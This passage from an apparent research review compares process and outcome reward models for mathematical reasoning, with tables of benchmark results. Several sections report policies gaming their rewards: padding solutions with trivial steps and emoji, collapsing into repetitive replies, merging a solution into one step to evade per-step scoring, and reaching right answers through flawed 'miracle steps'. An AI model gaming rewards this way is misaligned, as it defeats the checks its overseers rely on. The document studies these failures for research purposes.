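| Solution A: 0.30, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Solution B: 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

If the scores are success probabilities, A is the better choice because its completed solution has a 95% chance of being right. The last score already accounts for A's difficult start, so multiplying the scores would penalise A for it again. If the scores are instead the chances that each step is valid, A's first step is probably wrong, and a good third step doesn't change that. The product and the minimum then correctly favour B.

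Zhang and colleagues report that the last score works better for rollout-trained PRMs, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed best-of-8 results support the second half of this more clearly than the first:

| PRM | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on *Math-Shepherd* data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
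| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

The last score is the best choice for only one of the four rollout-trained PRMs, but using it changes which labels look better. The PRM trained on human labels beats the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data by 0.6 points with the product, but loses to it by 0.7 points with the last score.

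The scoring rule also matters for judges. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, scored 65.3 on best-of-8 when the team ranked solutions by the share of steps it labeled correct, and 67.6 when it compared solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament. This 2.3-point difference, which required no change in labels or training, is more than twice the gap between the team's rollout labels and the human labels.

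The team also found that four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome, caused by tuning PRMs for best-of-N. For a PRM trained on rollouts, there is a simpler explanation. Once a solution states its answer, its true probability of success is either 0 or 1, so a perfect forecast would reach its lowest value at the final step of every solution with a wrong answer.

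Jia and colleagues saw an extreme form of this. They trained a PRM on final answers, using its highest error score at any step as its prediction for the whole solution. The PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, in effect becoming an ORM. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model could fit the labels without learning to judge any earlier step.

### Cutoffs and consensus filtering

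Zhang and colleagues tested cutoffs stricter than the hard label's, which requires only one success. Using three million samples, they raised the required success rate in increments of one eighth, and results on both tests got worse as the cutoff rose. A stricter cutoff excludes more lucky recoveries, but it also marks more valid steps on hard problems as errors, and the second effect seems to have hurt results more. Sun and colleagues preferred a higher cutoff, but only after adjusting for the difficulty of each problem.

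The team's remedy was *consensus filtering*, which kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40% of the 860,000 samples met this condition. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Best-of-8 scores barely changed.

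The filter discards cases in which validity and success probability conflict. It removes a solution that opens with the equilateral assumption, because a careful judge objects to that step but the rollouts succeed. It often keeps a solution that opens with the coordinate expansion, because that step usually gets a hard label of 1. The PRM therefore trains on few invalid steps that lead to right answers. Yet the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released after filtering located the error in about 56% of the 521 flawed solutions with right answers. It probably learned to recognise those errors from similar ones that led to wrong answers.

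Hard and soft labels did about equally well on the full three million samples, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests after filtering cut the data to 1.5 million. The judge had confirmed every remaining hard label, so the hard labels were close to validity labels, while the soft labels were still success rates. This comes close to comparing training on validity with training on success rates using the same steps, and here too validity led to more correct answers. The test is imperfect because soft labels from eight rollouts are noisy and the team used a different loss function for them.

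The released PRMs did well on both tests. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3 on best-of-8 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. A 72-billion-parameter ORM chose answers almost as well as the larger PRM, scoring 68.9 on best-of-8, but its ProcessBench score for finding errors was only half as high, at 38.9. A best-of-8 score is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward model can check reasoning.

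### Step labels against outcome labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels were also better for choosing answers. Their first comparison trained the two models on different data. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, and the process reward model (PRM) learned from PRM800K, where most solutions are convincing but wrong. The PRM chose more correct answers at every number of candidate solutions tested, and its lead grew as candidates were added. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the PRM chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

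They then ran a controlled comparison, with their large PRM in place of human labellers. A smaller model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and they trained three series of reward models on identical solutions, using:

- a label for each step up to the first error, from the large PRM;
- a single label for each solution, also from the large PRM;
- a single label for each solution, from checking the final answer.

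With 500 candidates per test problem, step labels gave the most correct answers at every amount of training data. The PRM's single labels, one per solution, also gave noticeably more correct answers than final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the PRM catches but final-answer checks mark as correct.

Reward models trained on the label closer to validity did better, even though both kinds of single label carry the same amount of detail and the test graded only final answers. This counts against the idea that best-of-N simply favours reward models that tolerate flaws. A likely reason is that a flawed method can work on a training problem and fail on the next one. A reward model that has learned to give high scores to solutions that assume a triangle is equilateral will choose wrong answers when the question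 is about the triangle's angles.

Several differences could explain why step labels led to more correct answers here but not in the Qwen team's experiment. Here they were compared with a single label per solution, not with rollouts, which label every step. Some of their advantage may therefore come from showing where the error is, whether an error means an invalid step or one that makes a correct answer unlikely. The labelled solutions also came from the same model that wrote the test solutions, unlike the human-labelled solutions in the Qwen comparison. And with 500 candidates instead of eight, a valid solution is more likely to be among them, so preferring valid solutions means missing fewer correct answers.

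### Newer reward models

Gan and colleagues also found the reversal in 2026. They trained their model of broken and repaired prefixes, which is built on Qwen3-4B, on each source of labels separately and on both together. The best-of-N scores are averages over six solution-writing models and values of N from 8 to 128.

| Training labels | Best-of-N | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 72.0 | 58.3 |
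| Outcome labels | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

The first two rows differ by only about two points in each direction, and the two kinds of label again covered different solutions. The researchers also scored each solution by its last step, which should favour models that predict success. Adding outcome labels to the step labels improved error finding by 7.5 points, so the two kinds of label seem to complement each other.

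In the same study, a conventional PRM trained on human labels was used to choose among solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length. It chose a correct answer 46.0% of the time, worse than the 51.6% expected from random choice. A value model trained on outcomes reached 62.4%. Long reasoning traces contain many recoveries from mistakes, and PRM800K's labels don't cover these.

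Other results from 2026 suggest that PRMs can be trained to judge validity without losing correct answers. Jia and colleagues trained PRMs on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions in several ways. Their own method uses only final answers but treats a solution as no better than its worst step. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench and 55.2 on best-of-N, compared with 27.8 and 53.8 for hard rollout labels. It still does worse than PRMs trained on human step labels. In another experiment, they reduced PRM800K's human labels to one per solution, and the resulting PRM did nearly as well as one trained on every step label. Xie and colleagues correct rollout labels first for explicit revisions, then where the PRM's confident predictions differ from the labels. They report gains of up to 27 points in step-level F1 and 3.2 to 5.6 points on best-of-N.

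A model trained on outcome labels can also be used to find errors. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does this by classifying each step according to how much the model's score changes after it. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on outcome labels for mathematics averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench. The Qwen team's rollout-trained PRM averaged 40.1, although the base models differ. Most errors lower the chance of success, so a drop in score is a useful warning. But because the test tracks the chance of success rather than validity, even a perfect version would flag the valid coordinate expansion and pass the invalid equilateral assumption.

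Some newer PRMs are trained without step labels or final answers. One, from Gadetsky and colleagues, averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same base model used as a judge.

### Finer categories of error

ProcessBench records the location of the first error but not its type. To build *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert specific types of error into correct solutions from PRM800K, such as contradictions between steps, missing conditions and circular reasoning. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found more than 92% of the changes correct.

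On a combined score where random guessing gets 50, people scored 83.8, the best models of early 2025 scored 68.8, and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B scored 47.0. Several PRMs labeled nearly every step valid. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which was trained on rollouts, correctly labeled 95% of the valid steps but only 13% of the faulty ones.

Redundant steps were especially hard to detect. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 73.9 on the categories that test soundness but 50.4 on redundancy. This is unsurprising because a redundant step is valid and barely changes the chance of reaching a correct answer.

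Song and colleagues also checked whether PRMs that find more errors choose better answers. They ranked seven PRMs by benchmark score and by best-of-8 accuracy, then compared the rankings using Somers' D, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are opposite. The result was −0.05, which means that about as many of the 21 pairs of models were in the same order as in the opposite order. However, the best-of-8 scores only ranged from 72.7 to 75.1, so small sampling errors could reorder much of that ranking. The result rules out a very close relationship but not a moderate one.

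### Predicting both quantities

Since validity and success probability carry different information, a reward model could learn both. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) does this with a single quantity, the probability $h(t)$ that the reasoning first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. For solutions with correct answers, training maximises the probability that no step goes wrong,

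$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big),$$

and for the others it maximises the probability of an error at the labelled step. This uses both kinds of label but can't represent a conflict between them, because any solution with the right answer counts as free of errors.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, keep the quantities separate. Their model, BiRM, has one output trained on validity labels from a judge, DeepSeek-V3, and another trained on success rates from rollouts. The score of a prefix is

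$$f = g + \beta h,$$

where $g$ combines the validity scores so far, $h$ is the predicted success probability and $\beta$ sets its weight. The idea comes from A*, a search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost remaining.

With perfect predictions and $\beta = 1$, the lemma in the triangle example scores 1.70, the coordinate expansion 1.15, the equilateral assumption 0.90 and the sign error 0.02. The lemma scores highest because it is both valid and promising. The equilateral assumption scores higher than the coordinate expansion once $\beta$ exceeds 1.33, and higher than the lemma only once $\beta$ exceeds 5.

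The table gives average best-of-N accuracy across GSM8K, MATH-500 and Gaokao2023, with N between 128 and 512:

| Base model | Validity labels | Rollout labels | Both (BiRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.5 | 51.3 | 54.1 |

The combined model scored one to three points higher than the better of the other two. Rollout labels alone were no better than validity labels for choosing answers, which is another reason to doubt that part of the Qwen team's reversal. Soft labels worked slightly better than hard ones for BiRM's success output, as we would expect when the aim is to estimate a success rate.

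On the *PRMBENCH* problems, Chen and colleagues found that the PRM trained on validity was better at detecting errors in early steps, while the value model was better in later ones. An early error leaves the completer many chances to recover, so the probability of success may barely change. An error near the end leaves fewer chances and is more likely to make the final answer wrong. BiRM did better than both models at every stage.

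Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, add the two quantities together before training. Their target for step $t$ of a solution with $n$ steps is

$$r_t + \gamma^{\,n-t} z,$$

averaged over five rollouts, where $r_t$ is a score from the Qwen team's released PRM and $z$ is 1 if the rollout's final answer is correct. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a correct answer ten steps away adds only 0.35, so the score of an early step depends mostly on the PRM's judgement and that of a late step more on the final answer. This happens to suit the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

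Shen and colleagues used these scores to choose each next step on MATH problems and reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 76.3% using the Qwen PRM alone and 68.5% with no guidance. The combined method also considered how likely the policy was to write each candidate step, so predicting success may not account for all of the 3.6-point gain over the PRM alone.

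## What happens when policies are trained on each signal

A reward model used to select among finished solutions is limited to what the policy has already written. When its scores become a training reward, the policy learns to write whatever scores well, so a small gap between the scores and the researchers' aims can grow. Evaluating the trained policy requires measuring both how often its final answer is right and how often the reasoning behind a right answer is valid, but most studies report only how often the final answer is right.

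### Imitating solutions or rewarding answers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues took both measurements on GSM8K. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways. They trained one version to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. For the other, they prompted the model with five worked solutions, had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on those that reached the correct answer, repeating the cycle up to five times.

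At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. For each version, two people then checked the steps of 200 solutions that had correct answers.

| Training | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers | Range between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

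The low end of each range counts only the solutions that both raters faulted, and the high end counts those that either did.

The first two versions gave almost the same number of right answers, but the one trained on answers reached them through flawed reasoning nearly twice as often. The two ranges for flawed reasoning overlap because the raters often disagreed, but both ends of the range are higher for the answer-trained version. With 200 solutions each, and counting only sampling error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

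Answer accuracy shows little of this difference. The two versions were one percentage point apart in correct answers but more than seven apart in correct answers reached without a flaw, which the imitating version produced on about 69% of problems (0.777 × 0.886) and the answer-trained version on about 61%.

In one example, chosen for its bad reasoning, the problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days. The answer-trained model correctly calculates that he uses six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubles six to get the correct answer, 12. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize that false statement.

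### Training against the two reward models

Imitation teaches a model from whole solutions, without anyone scoring the steps. For a closer comparison, Uesato and colleagues also trained policies against an ORM and against a PRM with human labels. With the ORM, they sampled 96 complete solutions and trained on the one with the highest score. With the PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the best, and continued for up to 15 steps. They also used the reward models to choose among solutions at test time:

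| Policy trained on | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers | Range between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
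| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The methods that used the PRM had flawed reasoning rates of 3.5% and 3.8%, but training against the ORM did about as well, at 3.4% and 5.5%. Among 200 solutions, the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution. The policy in the fourth row learned from only the five human solutions in its prompt, but had less than half as much flawed reasoning as the policy trained directly on final answers.

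This is surprising because the ORM learned only from final answers. The likely explanation is that the two methods select training examples differently. Final-answer training keeps any solution that ends correctly, while ORM training uses only the one ranked most likely to be correct out of 96, and a lucky solution rarely ranks first. As described earlier, this ORM's predictions also agreed more with human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. The ORM and PRM also had much in common, since the researchers made the PRM by fine-tuning an ORM on human step labels.

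Training with the PRM did not produce more right answers either. Of the two policies that began with human solutions, the ORM-trained one got 31.2% of answers wrong and the PRM-trained one 34.4% when each wrote a single solution, taking the most likely token each time. With majority voting, the figures were 17.8% and 17.6%.

Sound reasoning may also make it easier to tell when an answer is right. Uesato and colleagues let the system decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident. Answer error fell about fivefold for the policy trained on human solutions, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM, but only threefold for the policy trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model can rely more on the steps when the steps are usually correct, but they did not test this.

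Choosing steps for their validity can also produce solutions that stall. While collecting PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues noticed that solutions extended from steps labelled acceptable often made little progress, even though each step was reasonable. They did not train a policy on the labels.

### Gains from rollout labels

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues rewarded policies after every step, using a PRM trained on rollout labels. For comparison, they trained other policies with an ORM that scored only the finished solution. They trained both groups of policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method.

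| Model and test | Before | ORM reward | Rollout-trained PRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The step rewards added between 0.8 and 2.4 points to what the ORM achieved.

Setlur and colleagues, who reward progress under a separate prover, report larger gains. On MATH, their method raised the accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by 11% and 15%, more than 7% beyond what outcome rewards achieved. It matched outcome rewards with about a sixth as much training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though they overtook it within a few updates.

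They attribute the gains mainly to exploration. An outcome reward makes every step of a failed solution less likely, while a progress reward can still reinforce the steps that helped. Policies trained with the progress reward solved more of the hard problems that the original model had missed in 256 attempts. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy trained on outcomes was less likely than the model before reinforcement learning to find a correct answer, probably because its solutions had become too similar.

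Both groups measured these gains by final answers, so their results don't show whether the new steps were valid. Uesato and colleagues' first two models had similar answer scores but differed considerably in how often their reasoning was valid. Checking validity matters more for progress rewards, because Setlur and colleagues expect that a policy may need to take incorrect steps to find the answer.

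### Extra steps for extra reward

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a similar PRM and got a much worse result. They labelled each step using eight rollouts and added the PRM's step scores to a reward for correct answers. A correct answer earned 5 and each step earned up to 1, so six steps with scores near 1 earned more than a correct answer.

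The policy, a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to write many short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later it wrote single words and an emoji, which scored only 0.12 to 0.20. But every positive score added to the total, which reached 146.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
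|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + ORM score | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with both | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta, the two limits on summed rewards, prevented the collapse. Two more familiar remedies, a fixed penalty per step and normalisation by length, looked less reliable. When Gao and colleagues inserted repetition into correct solutions, the padded version could still score higher under either remedy. *Math-Shepherd*'s policies may have avoided the problem because the models were limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for padding.

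Delta is closely related to rewarding progress. Because the later scores cancel, the return from any step onwards is that step's score plus the reward for the answer. PPO then subtracts an estimate of the average return from the same prefix. If the PRM predicts the probability of success, the result is roughly the step's advantage plus the usual credit for the outcome, which is close to Setlur and colleagues' combined score.

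Even with Clip, the gain over rewarding correct answers was less than one point. The choice of prover may partly explain this, since hard labels from eight rollouts of a 7-billion-parameter model amount to a strong prover for a policy of this size, perhaps too strong to be informative. The models, data and baselines also differed between the two studies, so this comparison is only suggestive. Gao and colleagues, too, evaluated their policies by final answers.

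### Rewarding the worst step

Human labels do not prevent this kind of gaming, since a pointless step can be valid. Cheng and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. When they summed its step scores, training collapsed by the 25th update, and by the 80th, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Basing credit on the lowest-scoring step instead kept training stable for more than 200 updates.

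| Starting model | Before | Correct answers only | Worst-step PRM reward only | PRM reward + answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

A reward based on human validity labels thus produced about as many right answers as a reward for correct answers, and on the Math models it needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. The largest figure, 53.3, depends heavily on AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where the combined reward beat the answer reward alone by 82.5% to 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, its lead averaged only 0.6 points. For the other two models, the lead was more evenly spread across benchmarks.

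These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect what happened later in training. Every run that used only the PRM reward eventually started giving the empty or irrelevant replies described earlier, at around update 270 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Policies can also learn to write fewer steps. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step from every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses 0.1. The policy therefore learned to put its whole solution into one step. The PRM then gave only one score and could no longer evaluate the process. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also cites reports of models that exploit reward models by writing very few steps.

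Checking answers did not always prevent training from collapsing either. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the weight of the PRM reward, some long, highly repetitive responses ended with the right answer and so passed the check. Training collapsed within five updates after they first appeared. The PRM did not detect them, probably because PRM800K contains no such repetition.

Cheng and colleagues' benchmarks grade only final answers. Their PRM was good at finding errors, scoring 57.5 on ProcessBench, but that score reflects its ability at the start of training. A policy that learns to get high scores from the PRM may start making errors that the PRM can't detect.

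### Rubrics for whole solutions

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured validity as well as accuracy in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers, then had four annotators look for flaws in its solutions that reached the correct answer. The flaws included dividing by a variable that might be zero, generalising from a few cases, and assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral. Another was the *miracle step*, in which a confused derivation suddenly produces the right result.

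Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come from answers the model memorised during pretraining. They asked the model for an answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely replies. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They note that this evidence is only correlational. If they are right, outcome training rewards the model for recalling an answer and writing some mathematics to precede it.

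Their alternative reward grades the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and a smaller model learned to apply the rubrics. The rubrics give points for choosing a strategy, carrying it out, linking the steps and reaching a conclusion. This avoids two of the problems above, because padding cannot raise a score past ten and a single true remark earns few points. The smaller model was better than a public PRM at spotting flawed solutions, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.38.

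They then trained the same base model again with this reward in place of the one for answers:

| Measure | Judge | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | Answer key | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 problems with a sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Flawed reasoning among right answers, four benchmarks | People | 37.7% (152 of 403) | 33.5% (153 of 457) |

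The first row is the second row plus the reported gap between the two measures. On this test of 30 competition problems, the rubric reward greatly increased both correct answers and sound solutions.

The second row depends on Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini also wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores for training the reward model. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human annotators' and found 88% agreement. Gemini was strict, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound. It accepted 8 of the outcome-trained model's flawed solutions and only 1 of the rubric-trained model's, so these mistaken acceptances, if anything, favoured the outcome-trained model.

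The human verdicts show a much smaller improvement, with a four-point difference in the share of flawed solutions, which is within sampling error. The comparison could understate the rubric-trained model's progress, because that model may have solved harder problems, where flaws are more common. Still, such a small difference fits poorly with the paper's headline result, a 71% drop in miracle steps.

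That drop, from 175 to 50, covers only one kind of flaw, as judged by Gemini. It also leaves out flawed solutions with a perfect rubric score, the ones this reward cannot correct. Solutions with unverified assumptions, the category that includes the equilateral triangle, fell only from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118.

Two solutions to one problem show how reasoning can improve without lowering the count of flawed solutions. The task is to find a point's starting position from its final position after six applications of the same transformation. The outcome-trained model wrongly treats parts of the transformation as the whole and reverses it only twice. It still gets the right answer because applying the transformation twice happens to return any point to where it began. The rubric-trained model identifies this property and uses it to solve the problem,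 then makes a slip while checking its work. Both solutions count as flawed, although only the first reaches its answer through faulty reasoning.

### Step scores when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines the two signals by giving priority to the answer check. GRPO compares a group of solutions to the same problem, so the model can't learn from answer rewards when every solution in the group is wrong. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model got every solution wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems. VeriGate uses ordinary answer rewards when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the Qwen team's released PRM only when all the answers are wrong.

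The table averages accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, standard GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Answers, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% | – |
| Product of PRM scores instead of answers | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% | – |
| VeriGate without the answer check | 21.7% | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

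VeriGate gains 3.0 and 1.6 points over standard GRPO. The paper reports these gains as 20% and 12% by averaging the relative gains on each benchmark, so solving one more AIME problem counts as a 50% improvement for the 7B model on that benchmark. For the smaller model, correcting GRPO closes more than half of the gap to VeriGate without using a PRM.

Restricting when the PRM applies helped more than refining how its scores assign credit. VeriGate did worse than standard GRPO without the answer check, but once the check was included, even a simple product of scores came within about a point of the full method. The product alone worked very badly for the smaller model, whereas Cheng and colleagues' worst-step reward had worked without any answers, at least until the policy learned to exploit it.

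Agrawal and colleagues also report better reasoning, but they measured it with another PRM, *Math-Shepherd*, which was not used in training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.142 on it, and those of the policy trained on the product of PRM scores averaged 0.033. On the PRM used in training, VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.201 and the other policy's averaged 0.508. This is good evidence that the other policy had learned the quirks of its own reward model.

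The comparison is weaker evidence that VeriGate makes reasoning more valid, because the *Math-Shepherd* PRM estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer and both policies solved under 2% of the problems in this test. It also leaves out standard GRPO, so it cannot show an improvement over training on answers alone.

VeriGate's protection against gaming also has a gap. Each step is credited with the sum of its own score and all later ones, relative to the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum changes nothing, but extra steps don't add the same amount to every sum. Suppose two wrong solutions have four and eight steps, all with a score of 0.5. The first step gets a sum of 2 in the short solution and 4 in the long one, when the average is 1.9. Training then strongly favours the first step of the longer solution, although that solution's steps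 are no better. The answer check limits this problem to groups in which every solution is wrong.

### Flaws that a policy can repeat

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. The damaging errors are those that reward something wrong that the policy can produce at will. In one experiment it cites, a policy trained against a PRM lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, which means much of that gain depended on the wording.

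Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, even when the check reads the answer perfectly. An unjustified shortcut that usually works would then be the damaging kind of error, because the policy can use it repeatedly.

They describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues that suggests when a policy will take up such a habit. The researchers altered the checker for a set of arithmetic problems to accept wrong answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a normal checker. When using the word worked only half the time, the policy did not adopt it. The damage depended on how often the policy initially used the word, multiplied by how much more reward the word earned than the alternatives.

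If shortcuts in reasoning follow the same rule, the equilateral assumption is a much greater risk for the first model in the triangle example than for the second. Both begin with it 20% of the time, but the assumption's advantage is 0.503 for the first model and 0.103 for the second, which can do the algebra.

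## Invalid steps that help and valid steps that hurt

An unjustified shortcut is more likely to remain after training if it makes a correct answer more likely. Some researchers look for such steps in real traces by grading the reasoning behind correct answers, while others change a trace and measure how often the model still succeeds. Grading shows how common flawed reasoning is, but showing that a flaw helped requires an experiment.

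### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts grade 5,062 proofs written by language models. The experts had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Most of the problems ask for a proof, but 112 come from 2025 contests that grade only the final answer. For these, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, and the experts judged whether the reasoning was a correct proof.

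Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but also requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The paper also reports that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. If that is a share of all problems, about a third of o3's right answers had flawed reasoning; if it is a share of the right answers, about two fifths did. Two experts grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one expert missed an error, so the true rates of flawed reasoning are probably slightly higher. Flawed proofs were more common on harder problems, as in the Qwen team's audit, and most common in geometry.

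In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found higher rates on 200 new olympiad-level problems. For each problem, the models had to find either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, and were told to give rigorous steps. One language-model judge checks the answer, and four others check for logical gaps, unjustified approximations, miscalculations and conclusions drawn from a few numerical cases. A solution counts as sound only if it passes all five.

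| Model | Right answers | Right answers with sound steps | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

The standard is strict enough that a solution can fail for replacing √2 with 1.414 in a derivation. Any one judge can reject a solution, so each judge's false alarms add to the total. On a human-labelled sample, the arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time, but it rejected just 6.8% of the test solutions, so it can't explain much of the gap. The other three step judges were right 91% to 96% of the time. For o3, the share of flawed solutions is close to the one from the Open Proof Corpus.

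Newer models appear to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning much less often. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, studied a metric from Wen and colleagues that counts a correct answer only if a language model also approves the reasoning. On four sets of competition problems, their main judge approved 61.6% of the solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. If the judge was accurate, the share of these solutions with flawed reasoning fell from 38% to 5%.

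However, Taşaltı and colleagues then showed that these approvals say little about the reasoning. They took 720 solutions with correct answers, edited them automatically, and recorded how often three judges accepted each version:

| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
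| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference, but the researchers did not check whether later steps used that number, so some of the edits may have been harmless. The last two rows give clearer evidence. Changing the answer throughout damages more of the solution than changing it only at the end, yet two of the three judges accepted the more damaged solutions more often. They seem to check mainly whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

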